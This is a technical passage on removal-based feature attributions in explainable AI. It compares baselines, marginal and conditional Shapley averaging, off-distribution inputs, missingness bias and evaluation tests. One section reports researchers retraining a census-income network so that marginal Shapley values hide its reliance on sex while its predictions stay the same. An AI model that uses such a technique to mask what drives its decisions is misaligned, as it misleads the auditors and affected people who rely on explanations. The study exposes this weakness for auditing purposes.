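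Mill's method supports a narrower claim, that the model gives a lower flu score because the fatigue entry is "no" instead of "yes". Changing the entry to "yes", with everything else fixed, raises the score from 0.40 to 0.80. This comparison doesn't show that "no fatigue" has an effect independent of the alternative. The removal score of 0.60 is harder to interpret as one of Mill's cases, because the model doesn't return it for "yes", "no" or a blank.

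## What to put in a removed feature's place

For the flu patient, removing "no fatigue" meant averaging the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Other rules handle a removed feature differently, and the table lists the main ones from Covert and colleagues' catalogue. S is the set of features kept, with values x_S, and R is the set removed. X_R is the set of replacement values for the features in R, and E is the average over many draws of X_R.

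| Rule | Score for the kept features | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, r_R), where r is a fixed value such as zero, grey or the mean | r is neutral for this model | One run of f per mask |
| Marginal averaging | E[f(x_S, X_R)], copying X_R from random rows of the data | f gives sensible scores for mixtures of two rows | One run of f per row drawn |
| Product of single-feature distributions | E[f(x_S, X_R)], copying each removed value from a different row | f gives sensible scores for mixtures of many rows | One run of f per draw |
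| Conditional averaging | E[f(x_S, X_R)], drawing X_R from the values that are likely given x_S | Someone can work out which values are likely | A different distribution for every mask |
| Generative model | f(x_S, X_R), where a second model invents X_R to fit x_S | The second model imitates the data well | Training the second model, then running both |
| Network trained to accept gaps | g(x_S, gap markers) | g has learned the average of f for every mask | Training g for each f, then one run of g per mask |
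| Separate retrained models | f_S(x_S) | Each model is close to the best possible for its features | 2ᴹ trainings for M features |

Marginal averaging and the product rule differ only when at least two features are missing. Suppose two columns always match, and are 0 or 1 equally often, and f returns 1 only if both are 1. With both columns removed, marginal averaging takes their values from the same row and gives 0.5, while the product rule takes them from separate rows and gives 0.25. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the product rule simplifies the computation but produces even more impossible combinations. The analysts in that study still rated the product rule the clearest variant.

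The last three rules in the table approximate conditional averaging. Covert and colleagues show that each would match it exactly if training were perfect. Retraining a separate model for each subset gives the simplest learning task, but the number of models makes it impractical for more than a few features.

### Two columns that always agree

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to show why the choice of replacement matters. The example has the same two columns, but the model returns the value in the first column and ignores the second. The row to explain is (1, 1), so the score is 1. A column's credit is its Shapley value, which here is the average of its effect when it is added first and its effect when it is added second.

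| Rule | Neither kept | Only first kept | Only second kept | Both kept | Credit of first | Credit of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Marginal and conditional averaging give different scores only when the second column alone is kept. Marginal averaging fills the first column with 0 half the time, even though the row (0, 1) never occurs in the data. Conditional averaging always fills it with 1, because the first column must be 1 when the second is 1. Under conditional averaging, the second column therefore raises the score from 0.5 to 1 if it is added first and adds nothing if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 0.25.

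The model never uses the second column, so a credit of 0.25 looks like a mistake. A credit of zero may also look wrong, because knowing the second column is enough to predict the model's output perfectly. *Null importance* (2026) argues that, in general, the meaning of a zero depends entirely on how the method scores partial inputs. With marginal averaging, a feature that f ignores always gets zero, but a feature that f uses can also get zero if its positive and negative effects cancel.

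### Typing in a value or observing it

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. They then assumed that features are independent and computed marginal averages, which are much easier to obtain. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages from the start.

They distinguish the facts about a person or object from the values a program receives. The two normally match, but someone can type in a different value. In the example, observing a 1 in the second column tells you that the first column is also 1, but typing a 1 into the second column doesn't change the first.

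On this view, keeping a feature means setting an input. Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference writes this as do(X_S = x_S), to distinguish values that someone sets from values that someone observes:

E[output given do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is marginal averaging. Setting some inputs doesn't affect the others, so the removed features keep their usual joint distribution. This is also a reason to prefer marginal averaging to the product rule, which doesn't preserve that distribution. The argument assumes only that the program's inputs determine its output, which is true of any model, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

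This seems right if the question is which entries the model uses. But the intervention also produces the row (0, 1), and the data don't show what a good model should return for it.

### Models that differ only where there is no data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues base their main objection on such rows in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). When features depend on one another, many different formulas give the same outputs on all real data. Marginal averaging gives these formulas different explanations because it also runs them on rows that never occur. In the two-column example, all three models below return 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1).

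| Model | Marginal credits for (1, 1) | Conditional credits for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| first column | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| second column | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 4 × first − 3 × second | 2 and −1.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Marginal credits can be extreme, as the third model shows. A user who enters only real rows could not tell this model from the other two, but its explanation contains a large negative credit for a column that always agrees with the output.

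Frye and colleagues tested whether someone could hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from marginal Shapley values. They trained a neural network on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched the entry for sex. The new network gave the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. The marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

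The zero is correct in that the new network hardly responds to the entry for sex. But the network's predictions barely changed, so it would be wrong to conclude that it treats men and women alike. Other columns presumably supply the same information.

Conditional averaging has the opposite weakness. In Rudin's example of a rearrest model that uses only age and criminal history, it would also give credit to race. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage because it can expose hidden discrimination, but the credit alone isn't enough to tell whether the model uses race, a substitute for race, or something legitimate that happens to differ between groups. Computing both marginal and conditional values is more informative. If the marginal value for race is zero and the conditional value is large, the next step is to find out which other columns carry information about race.

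Frye and colleagues also argue that a model's output on unrealistic inputs is uncontrolled, and they measured errors in explanations that result from it.

### Estimating the likely values

Conditional averaging is easy in the two-column example because each value of one column determines the other. With real data, it requires estimating which values the removed features are likely to take for every combination of kept features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) extends KernelSHAP with several ways to do this.

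One method is to estimate the removed features from the known ones, assuming that all features follow a joint normal distribution. The estimates then depend only on the known values and the features' means and covariances. Suppose two columns have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the model returns the first column. If only the second column is known, the best guess for the first is ρ times the second. For the input (1, 1), the credits are then 1 − ρ/2 for the first column and ρ/2 for the second. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.55 and 0.45. With no correlation, the result is the same as with marginal averaging.

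When the data is far from a bell curve, Aas and colleagues instead look for training rows whose kept features resemble those of the explained row. Closer rows get more weight, through an exponential kernel like LIME's. A very wide kernel weights all rows equally, which is the same as marginal averaging, while a very narrow one makes the result depend on a handful of rows. The approach works well when few features are kept, but close matches become rare as more are kept. Aas and colleagues therefore also tried using similar rows for up to three kept features and the bell curve for more.

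*ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in these estimates carry over into the explanation. If the estimates wrongly implied that the two identical columns agree only 80% of the time, the credits would be 0.35 and 0.15 instead of 0.25 each. A reader could not detect this error from the explanation.

Frye and colleagues compared two learned alternatives. The first is a generative model that fills in the removed features. The second is a network that receives the kept features, with −1 in place of each removed one, and learns to predict the score that f gives the complete input. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average score of all complete inputs that share the kept features, which is the conditional average. The table shows the mean squared difference between the score for a partial input and the score for the complete one.

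| Dataset | Marginal averaging | Generative model | Network trained to accept gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

No method can reach zero, because a partial input doesn't determine the full score. On the drug data, which has only ten yes-or-no features, Frye and colleagues could calculate the best possible value, 0.0436. The network trained to accept gaps nearly reached it, and needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generative model for the same precision. But the generative model can serve any number of models trained on the same data, while the network has to be retrained for each one.

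These results show which method best approximates conditional averaging, but not whether conditional averaging is the right goal, because conditional averages minimize the error measure by definition. The experiments on both sides of the dispute have the same problem. Aas and colleagues measured how far each method's values were from the exact conditional Shapley values, and found that standard KernelSHAP did worse than their versions when features were strongly correlated. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured how far each method's values were from the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, which is the exact marginal Shapley value. Marginal averaging came closer to it.

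### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither rule is better in general. They recommend marginal averaging for learning how a particular model behaves and conditional averaging for learning about the world from the model. Conditional averaging spreads credit over all the features that carry the same information.

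Their example of the first purpose is a bank that rejects loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds, to predict default on loans from the site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value in turn and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But in a linear model, replacing a feature with its average changes the log odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to lower the risk at least as fast. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument more than it tests it. Applicants also usually can't change one feature without changing others related to it.

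For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. This is a fairer test because the researchers knew which genes mattered without relying on either method.

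An elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, shares its coefficients among correlated genes. Marginal values for the elastic net recovered the genes about as well as conditional values for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop. For scientific questions, it may therefore be better to change the model than to change how features are removed.

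Conditional credits also depend on which features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the other features received less. In the two-column example, a third identical column would reduce each conditional credit from 0.25 to 0.17. The marginal credits would stay at 0.5 for the first column and zero for the others.

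Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, had already objected to credit for unused features. Sarpong and Commey report that the paper lists at least four quantities that people call the Shapley value of a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi also found a problem with both marginal and conditional averaging. Suppose a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). If the first feature is 2 in 90% of the data and the second in 50%, their credits are 0.1 and 0.5, even though the model treats them the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the credits explain why the score differs from the average, and an unusual value contributes more to that difference. Their reply is convincing for that question, but a reader who thinks the credits describe the model's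 formula would be misled.

According to Chen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2020) were more sceptical, suggesting that having two separate approaches is an irreconcilable problem for using Shapley values to attribute predictions. That goes too far if each approach can be used to answer a clear question of its own, but it is a fair warning about software that reports "the" Shapley value without naming the rule.

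Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional averaging. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) attributes the disagreement to the different assumptions that each rule makes in place of missing causal information. He considers conditional averaging causally unsound and prefers marginal averaging. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, repeats the objection that marginal averaging uses a model's output for implausible combinations of feature values, which has little practical relevance.

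A third position uses knowledge of which features cause which. Slides by Bucur (2025) compare ways of dividing credit when one feature causes another and the model uses only the effect. One gives all the credit to the feature the model uses, another splits it evenly, and a third gives the root cause credit for everything it passes on. If the first of the two identical columns were a copy of the second, this last method would give the second column the full 0.5, although the model never uses it.

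Causal knowledge also matters for people who use conditional values to study the world. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that data alone can't support conclusions about the world, even with two features. Suppose a faulty thermometer shows a patient's fever plus the excess warmth of the room, and the two vary independently and to the same extent. A model estimates the fever by subtracting the room's warmth from the reading. For a healthy patient in a room one degree too warm, the reading is 1 and the estimate is 0. The conditional credits are 0.25 for the reading and −0.25 for the room. The model does subtract the room's warmth, but a researcher who took the credits as medical findings would conclude that warm rooms reduce fever. Marginal averaging would not prevent this mistake, because its credits are 1 and −1. *cc-Shapley* changes the calculation to account for the causal structure, which someone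 has to know first.

Marginal averaging seems the better default for explaining a single prediction of a given model, because most readers will assume that the model uses any feature that gets credit. The case for it is weaker when features are so closely related that most combinations of values from different rows are impossible.

### The consistency theorem and its premise

Covert and colleagues defend conditional averaging by proving that it is the only way to extend f to partial inputs that is consistent with a given distribution of the data. "Consistent" means that the scores for all subsets of features together satisfy the laws of probability.

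The proof treats f(x) as the probability of a class given all the features, and F(x_S) as its probability given only the kept ones. Let q be the assumed distribution of the features. The law of total probability then leaves no choice:

F(x_S) = Σ f(x_S, x_R) · q(x_R given x_S)

The sum is over all possible values of the removed features. For the flu patient, "yes" and "no" are equally common, so the sum gives the removal score of 0.60. Any other score would be inconsistent with the model's scores for "yes" and "no". The same argument applies to models that predict a quantity, with averages in place of probabilities.

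Marginal averaging can break these laws. An example is the earlier model that returns 1 only if both identical columns are 1. Marginal averaging gives 0.5 when neither column is known. When only the first column is known, it gives 0.5 if that column is 1 and 0 if it is 0. Both values are equally common, so the two scores average 0.25, but they should average 0.5, the score with neither column known. They don't because marginal averaging treats the columns as dependent when it removes both and as independent when it removes only one.

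Some other rules are consistent, but with a distribution other than the true data distribution. The product rule is consistent with one in which all features are independent, and a baseline with one in which every feature always has its baseline value. The theorem doesn't determine which distribution to use, but Covert and colleagues call the true one the natural choice.

The mathematics is sound, so the theorem's conclusion depends on the premise that a score for a partial input must be a conditional probability. Covert and colleagues propose this premise without claiming to have proved it. It is reasonable for someone who intends to use partial scores as predictions, such as a doctor who wants to know the risk of flu before asking about fatigue. Janzing and colleagues would reject it because they treat a partial score as the model's average output when certain inputs are set. That average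 isn't an estimate of how likely flu is among patients with those symptoms, so it doesn't have to obey the probability laws that apply to such estimates.

Frye and colleagues show that if f is a perfect model of the data, the conditional scores become the true probabilities of the outcome given the kept features. They confirmed this approximately by training 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of the ten features in the drug data. The accuracy that each feature added agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest. In the perfect case, anyone could compute the explanation from the data without running f. The explanation would describe which features are informative but not how f combines them. Defenders of the premise accept this consequence, but it weakens the premise as a basis for explaining models.

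### Black, blurred and random baselines

Image explanations usually use a baseline instead of conditional averaging, because it is hard to list the likely contents of a missing patch. Different baselines can produce very different explanations of the same prediction.

In an invented example, a model identifies a black beetle with striped legs against a pale sky. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and each patch has two pixels. The last four columns show the results of Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models, which sums coefficient × (original − replacement) over the pixels in a patch.

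| Patch | Pixels | Model's coefficients | Black baseline | White baseline | Blurred baseline | Random baseline (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black body | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pale sky | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Striped leg | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a black baseline, the beetle's body gets no credit, because replacing black with black changes nothing. A white baseline makes the body the most important patch. Blurring removes only the stripes, so the leg gets all the credit, assuming that the blur doesn't mix the patches. Random pixels have an average brightness of 0.5, so all three patches get some credit. With a single random baseline, the body's credit would typically be off by about 0.4, and only an average over many draws gives the values in the last column.

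Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee describe the same tendencies in real photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). They used integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from the baseline to the image. A baseline of one colour hides the importance of pixels in that colour, while a blurred baseline gives more importance to fine detail than to smooth areas.

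None of these baselines is neutral for every image. Grey would be a poor choice for a photograph of an elephant, just as black is for the beetle. A practical check is to repeat the explanation with at least two baselines of very different colours. If a patch scores high with white but low with black, the low score probably reflects the patch's colour.

### Disabling parts inside a network

Researchers face the same choice when they disable part of a network to find out what it does, which they call ablation. Covert and colleagues note that removal can explain a hidden layer or any other step of a computation, as well as the final output. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, so both use baselines. Resampled ablation copies the output that the part produced for another random input, which corresponds to marginal averaging. Optimal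 ablation uses the constant that harms the network's performance least, so that the remaining loss is due more to the missing information than to a badly chosen replacement. If a unit's output always lies between 8 and 12, for example, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they have never received. The network may fail for that reason even if the unit's variation between 8 and 12 has no effect on the prediction.

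## When altered inputs are unlike any real input

An off-distribution input is one unlike anything in the model's training data. The objection to explanations that rely on such inputs has four steps:

1. Removing features at random produces many off-distribution inputs.
2. Training reduces the model's errors on the training data. Its outputs for very different inputs depend on the type of model, its settings and its random starting values.
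3. A local surrogate imitates the outputs for the altered inputs.
4. Its coefficients may therefore describe behaviour that never occurs on real inputs.

Suppose a clinic's table has columns for sex and pregnancy. Half the patients are women, and a fifth of the women are pregnant. Two models both give a risk of 0.5 to pregnant women and 0.1 to everyone else in the table. For a pregnant man, model A returns 0.1 and model B returns 0.9, and no patient record could show which is better.

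Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that a method that shuffles columns will test pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Default tabular LIME draws each column separately, so it does this too. Among 5,000 samples, about 250 are pregnant men and 250 are pregnant women. With the default kernel, the explanations for a pregnant woman are:

| Model | Score for pregnant men | Coefficient of "woman" | Coefficient of "pregnant" |
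|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.06 | +0.56 |

The coefficient of "woman" changes sign between the models, although they make the same prediction for every real patient. Frye and colleagues raised the same objection to marginal Shapley values.

Someone who knows that men can't be pregnant can easily fix this by discarding the samples of pregnant men and refitting. Both models then get 0 for "woman" and +0.40 for "pregnant". But most tables have many columns, and nobody has a list of all the combinations that can't occur.

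### Forests and networks where there is no data

Hooker and Mentch studied permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. This method describes the whole model rather than one prediction, but like marginal averaging, it creates rows that combine values from different real rows.

In one simulation, two columns had a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome depended only on the first. A random forest trained on 200 points learned this well where there was data, but in the empty corners, where one column is high and the other low, its output depended on both columns. The forest's trees have no training points there, so each returns the average of a group that extends into the corner from elsewhere. This group has high values in both columns in some trees and low values in both in others. Shuffling the second column moves many points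 into these corners and changes their predictions, so a column with no effect on the outcome appears to matter.

A larger simulation used ten columns with known effects and 2,000 rows. Five columns had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9. Permutation importance for random forests and small neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a column with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the right order, so the error requires both correlated columns and a flexible model, whose outputs can be wrong away from the data. For neural networks, the outputs in the corners without data varied widely from one training run to the next.

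In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) say that errors from unrealistic inputs affect every non-trivial importance measure based on unrestricted shuffling, and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate these errors.

Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME from their criticism because it uses the model's behaviour close to real data. The exemption is fair for a version that adds a little noise to the input, but wrong for default tabular LIME, whose explanation is close to an average over the whole table.

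### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use "missingness bias" for errors that come from the blanked-out regions of an image instead of from what remains visible. In one example, they blacked out random squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and the classifier's answer changed to "crossword puzzle". That answer fits the altered picture but doesn't show which part of the flatworm mattered.

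Their main experiment compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides filters across a complete rectangle of pixels, so every removed patch needs a replacement colour. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches labelled with their positions. It can run on only the remaining patches, so the researchers left the removed ones out of its input.

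Blacking out half of each image shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image gone, they were largely unrelated to the subject. ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction, and when the prediction changed, the new one was usually a related class.

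Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight different replacement colours. For ResNet-50, the top patches chosen with two different colours agreed barely more than two random selections would. For ViT-S the agreement was perfect, but this is not evidence in the model's favour, because its patches were dropped rather than replaced with a colour.

The comparison of answers is better evidence for dropping patches. ViT-S copes with partial images even though it was not trained on them, but there is no guarantee that other networks will. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that built-in support for missing values can even make the bias worse. This happened on two medical tables with XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree model that accepts missing values.

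Sridhar and colleagues also tested a larger vision transformer and Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. They measured the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class before and after random removals:

bias = Σ p′(c) · ln( p′(c) / p(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model puts in class c, and p′(c) is the share of altered ones. If a model calls half of all complete brain scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the altered ones, the bias is 0.37. In the paper's tests, blacking out patches shifted a transformer's predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible.

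If the removals cover some of the tumours, a good model should predict "healthy" more often, but this measure counts that as bias. It would also give a perfect score of zero to a model that answered at random in the original proportions.

### A token that training never used

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a clear example for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then explains its answers by replacing the word with a mask token, a placeholder that marks a gap. Every explanation compares the word's score with the placeholder's score. No training example for this task contains the placeholder, so its score depends largely on the model's starting values and settings. Retraining the model on the same data with another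 random seed could therefore produce different explanations.

One study tested five ways of removing words on two text tasks, using ten training runs each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. It removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell, assuming that a larger fall meant the altered inputs were less like real ones. Accuracy fell relatively little when words were replaced with the mask token or when the network was made to ignore their positions. Replacing words with a vector of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than the best method did.

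Filling the gaps with BERT's own guesses and averaging the results was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. This is surprising because the filled-in sentences should look more natural than sentences full of gaps. A likely reason is that a plausible new word adds evidence of its own. If "very" replaces "not" in "not good", the text is fluent and the classifier correctly changes its answer. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how unlike real text an altered input is when the replacement has a meaning.

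### Painting in a plausible replacement

The same difficulty affects images. Sridhar and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues (2018) and Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) for methods in which a second model fills the removed region with realistic content.

Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for "dog" when a face is visible and 0.3 when it isn't. The face is removed and a painting model fills the gap, adding another dog's face nine times out of ten, based on the body and the lead. The average score is then 0.84, so the face seems to contribute 0.06 instead of 0.60. Every altered picture looks realistic, but the contribution appears small mainly because a face is easily predicted from the rest of a dog. The explanation therefore depends partly on the painting model's assumptions.

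*LIME-LLM*, by Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to text with a current language model. For each mask, the language model keeps the retained words exactly and writes new words in the gaps, so the sentence stays fluent. Each explanation uses only 20 such sentences. The language model is instructed to preserve the classifier's original answer in half of them and to push the text towards a different answer in the other half. In the second half, the masks more often remove words that already seem important, and the language model may not replace them with synonyms.

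The tests used 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly. The scores below are AUCs, here the chance that a word people marked as important ranks above an unmarked one, so random ranking would score 0.5. LLiMe is an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase freely.

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
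| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM, GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| LIME-LLM, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

Mihaila and colleagues conclude that fluent replacements improve fidelity. The table doesn't establish this, because it compares explanations with people's judgments, not with the classifier's behaviour. If a classifier relied on a film's title, a correct explanation would highlight the title and score badly against those judgments.

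LIME's scores are also odd, because reversing its ranking for the ungrammatical sentences would give 0.745, better than anything in the table. Its actual score is so far below 0.5 that the ranking does carry a signal, but in reverse, which contradicts Mihaila and colleagues' claim that broken sentences provide no signal here. The reversal may come from how the comparison handles the sign of the coefficients.

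The last three rows are the most informative about assumptions. The classifiers and texts are the same, yet changing the language model moves the score for film reviews from 0.681 to 0.578. Mihaila and colleagues take these results as evidence of robustness, since all three versions beat LIME, but the results also show that the explanation depends on which model fills the gaps. This dependence starts earlier, because the researchers tuned their instructions partly on words that Claude had picked out as important.

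With 20 samples, a sentence of more than 20 words has more coefficients than data points, so the fitted coefficients depend partly on a penalty term. Each explanation also needs a call to a large language model, which may refuse the request. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the toxic posts, probably because of safety filters.

### Teaching the model to expect gaps

Another option is to train the model on altered inputs. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text with at least half of its words removed, under the original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal rules. Jain and colleagues got similar improvements with ResNet-50 by removing half the image patches during training, while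 ViT-S hardly changed.

This works only for people who can train the model. It also produces a different model, which they have to deploy if the explanations are to describe the decisions people receive. The method assumes that a text's label still applies after words are removed. If "not good" loses its first word, the training copy is "good" with a gap in front, still labelled "negative". From many such copies, the model learns how often texts with the remaining words are negative. Its scores for partial inputs therefore move towards conditional averages, which can give credit to a word merely because it tends to accompany another.

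Another remedy corrects the model's outputs without changing the model itself. MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, takes the model's raw class scores z for an altered input and replaces them with Wz + b. It chooses W and b so that the corrected answer matches the model's answer for the complete input as often as possible. The researchers recommend a separate correction for each proportion of removed features. Retraining reduced the bias more on brain scans, but MCal often did better elsewhere and needed only a tiny fraction of the computation.

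However, MCal's target is questionable because it corrects the model's output towards its original answer regardless of what was removed. If that answer was "tumour", MCal pushes the output towards "tumour" even when the removed region contained the tumour. It may therefore undo part of the model's proper response to losing evidence. And if a hospital keeps using the uncorrected model, the explanation describes a different model from the one in use.

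### Tests that delete the top-ranked features

Researchers often judge explanations by a deletion test. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the tester removes features from the input in order of their attributions, and the model's score should fall quickly if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features in the same order. The result of each test is summarised by the area under the curve of the score against the number of features removed or added.

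Tests that score an explanation by removing the patches it ranks highest also need a removal rule, so they have the same problem. On ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues compared LIME's explanation of the network with one from a separately trained ResNet-50, one from ViT-S and a random one. Blacking out the top patches changed the network's answers at about the same rate for all four. The black squares affected the answers more than the loss of any particular patch did, so the test didn't distinguish a good explanation from a random one. When patches were dropped from ViT-S's input instead, the network's own explanation scored clearly higher than the others. The test also worked on ResNet-50 once the network had been trained on images with missing patches.

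A test can also favour the method that shares its removal rule. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, a method that sets features to zero, should in theory do best when the test records changes in probability. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six methods changed with the replacement value. The tests are still standard. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses them on 1,000 images, with two kinds of replacement because the results are sensitive to this choice. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are enough along the sequence of altered images used in the test.

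Hase and colleagues found that strange inputs make it easy to score well on such tests. One of their measures keeps only the top-ranked words, between 5% and 50% of the text, and records how much the model's confidence drops. They compared LIME with a random search that tried many selections of words and kept the one that scored best on this same measure. With the same number of model runs, the random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the search found fragments on which ordinary BERT was 1.5 points more confident than on the full text. After BERT was trained on text with gaps, its confidence was 15.4 points lower on the best fragments than on the full text. Much of the search's success with ordinary BERT had therefore come from the model's erratic confidence in fragments, though on the other datasets training with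 gaps changed this measure much less.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the removed pixels held information the rest of the image lacks.

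But the new model may get the same information from other features. The earlier model returns the first of two identical columns, so a correct explanation ranks that column highest. ROAR deletes it, the new model uses the second column, and accuracy stays the same, so the correct explanation fails the test. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, retraining likewise reduced the importance of correlated columns.

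The gaps can also reveal the correct class. If the explanations for handwritten 4s always mark the opening at the top, every 4 will have a blank square there, and the new model can learn to identify 4s by the square. As Hase and colleagues point out, ROAR can only assess a large set of explanations together, so a user can't use it to check whether one explanation is right.

### How far an explanation can move

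Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved limits on how much an explanation can change. Let φ(f, x) be the list of attributions for input x, and let M be the number of features. For Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out effects with a baseline or marginal averaging, a change in the input satisfies

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖ ≤ 2√M · L · ‖x − x′‖

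The double bars denote straight-line distance, and L is the steepest rate at which f can change. With conditional averaging, L becomes L + 2BV, where B is the largest possible size of a score and V is an upper limit on how fast the likely values of the removed features change with the kept ones. The bound is therefore looser when features depend strongly on one another.

For a change in the model from f to f′, the limit is

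‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√M · (largest difference between f and f′)

With a baseline or marginal averaging, the largest difference between the models is taken over all possible inputs, while with conditional averaging it is taken over real inputs only. Models A and B from the clinic differ by 0.8 on pregnant men, so the limit for marginal Shapley values is 2√2 × 0.8 = 2.26. The actual difference for the pregnant woman is 0.28. With conditional averaging, the limit is zero because the models agree on all real patients.

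An intermediate result shows the role of strange inputs directly. Suppose two models differ by at most δ in some region, and a share Q of the altered inputs falls inside it. Then their scores after removal differ by at most

δQ + 2B(1 − Q)

If only "pregnant" is kept, half the altered rows in the clinic are men, so Q is 0.5. With δ = 0 and B = 1, the limit is 1, and the real difference is 0.4. Agreement within a region guarantees less as the altered inputs get further from that region.

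Lin and colleagues concede that their limits are often far too cautious. The limits also give no factor for LIME, because its weights depend on the kernel, the penalty and the intercept. No limit of the first kind can hold for default tabular LIME, because it jumps at bin edges. One practical result carried over to real data, where training networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to make their outputs change more gradually, also made their Shapley values more stable.

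Stable explanations can still be inaccurate. If a model's scores for pregnant men varied smoothly but were meaningless, similar patients would get similarly misleading explanations.

### "It is still the model's behaviour"

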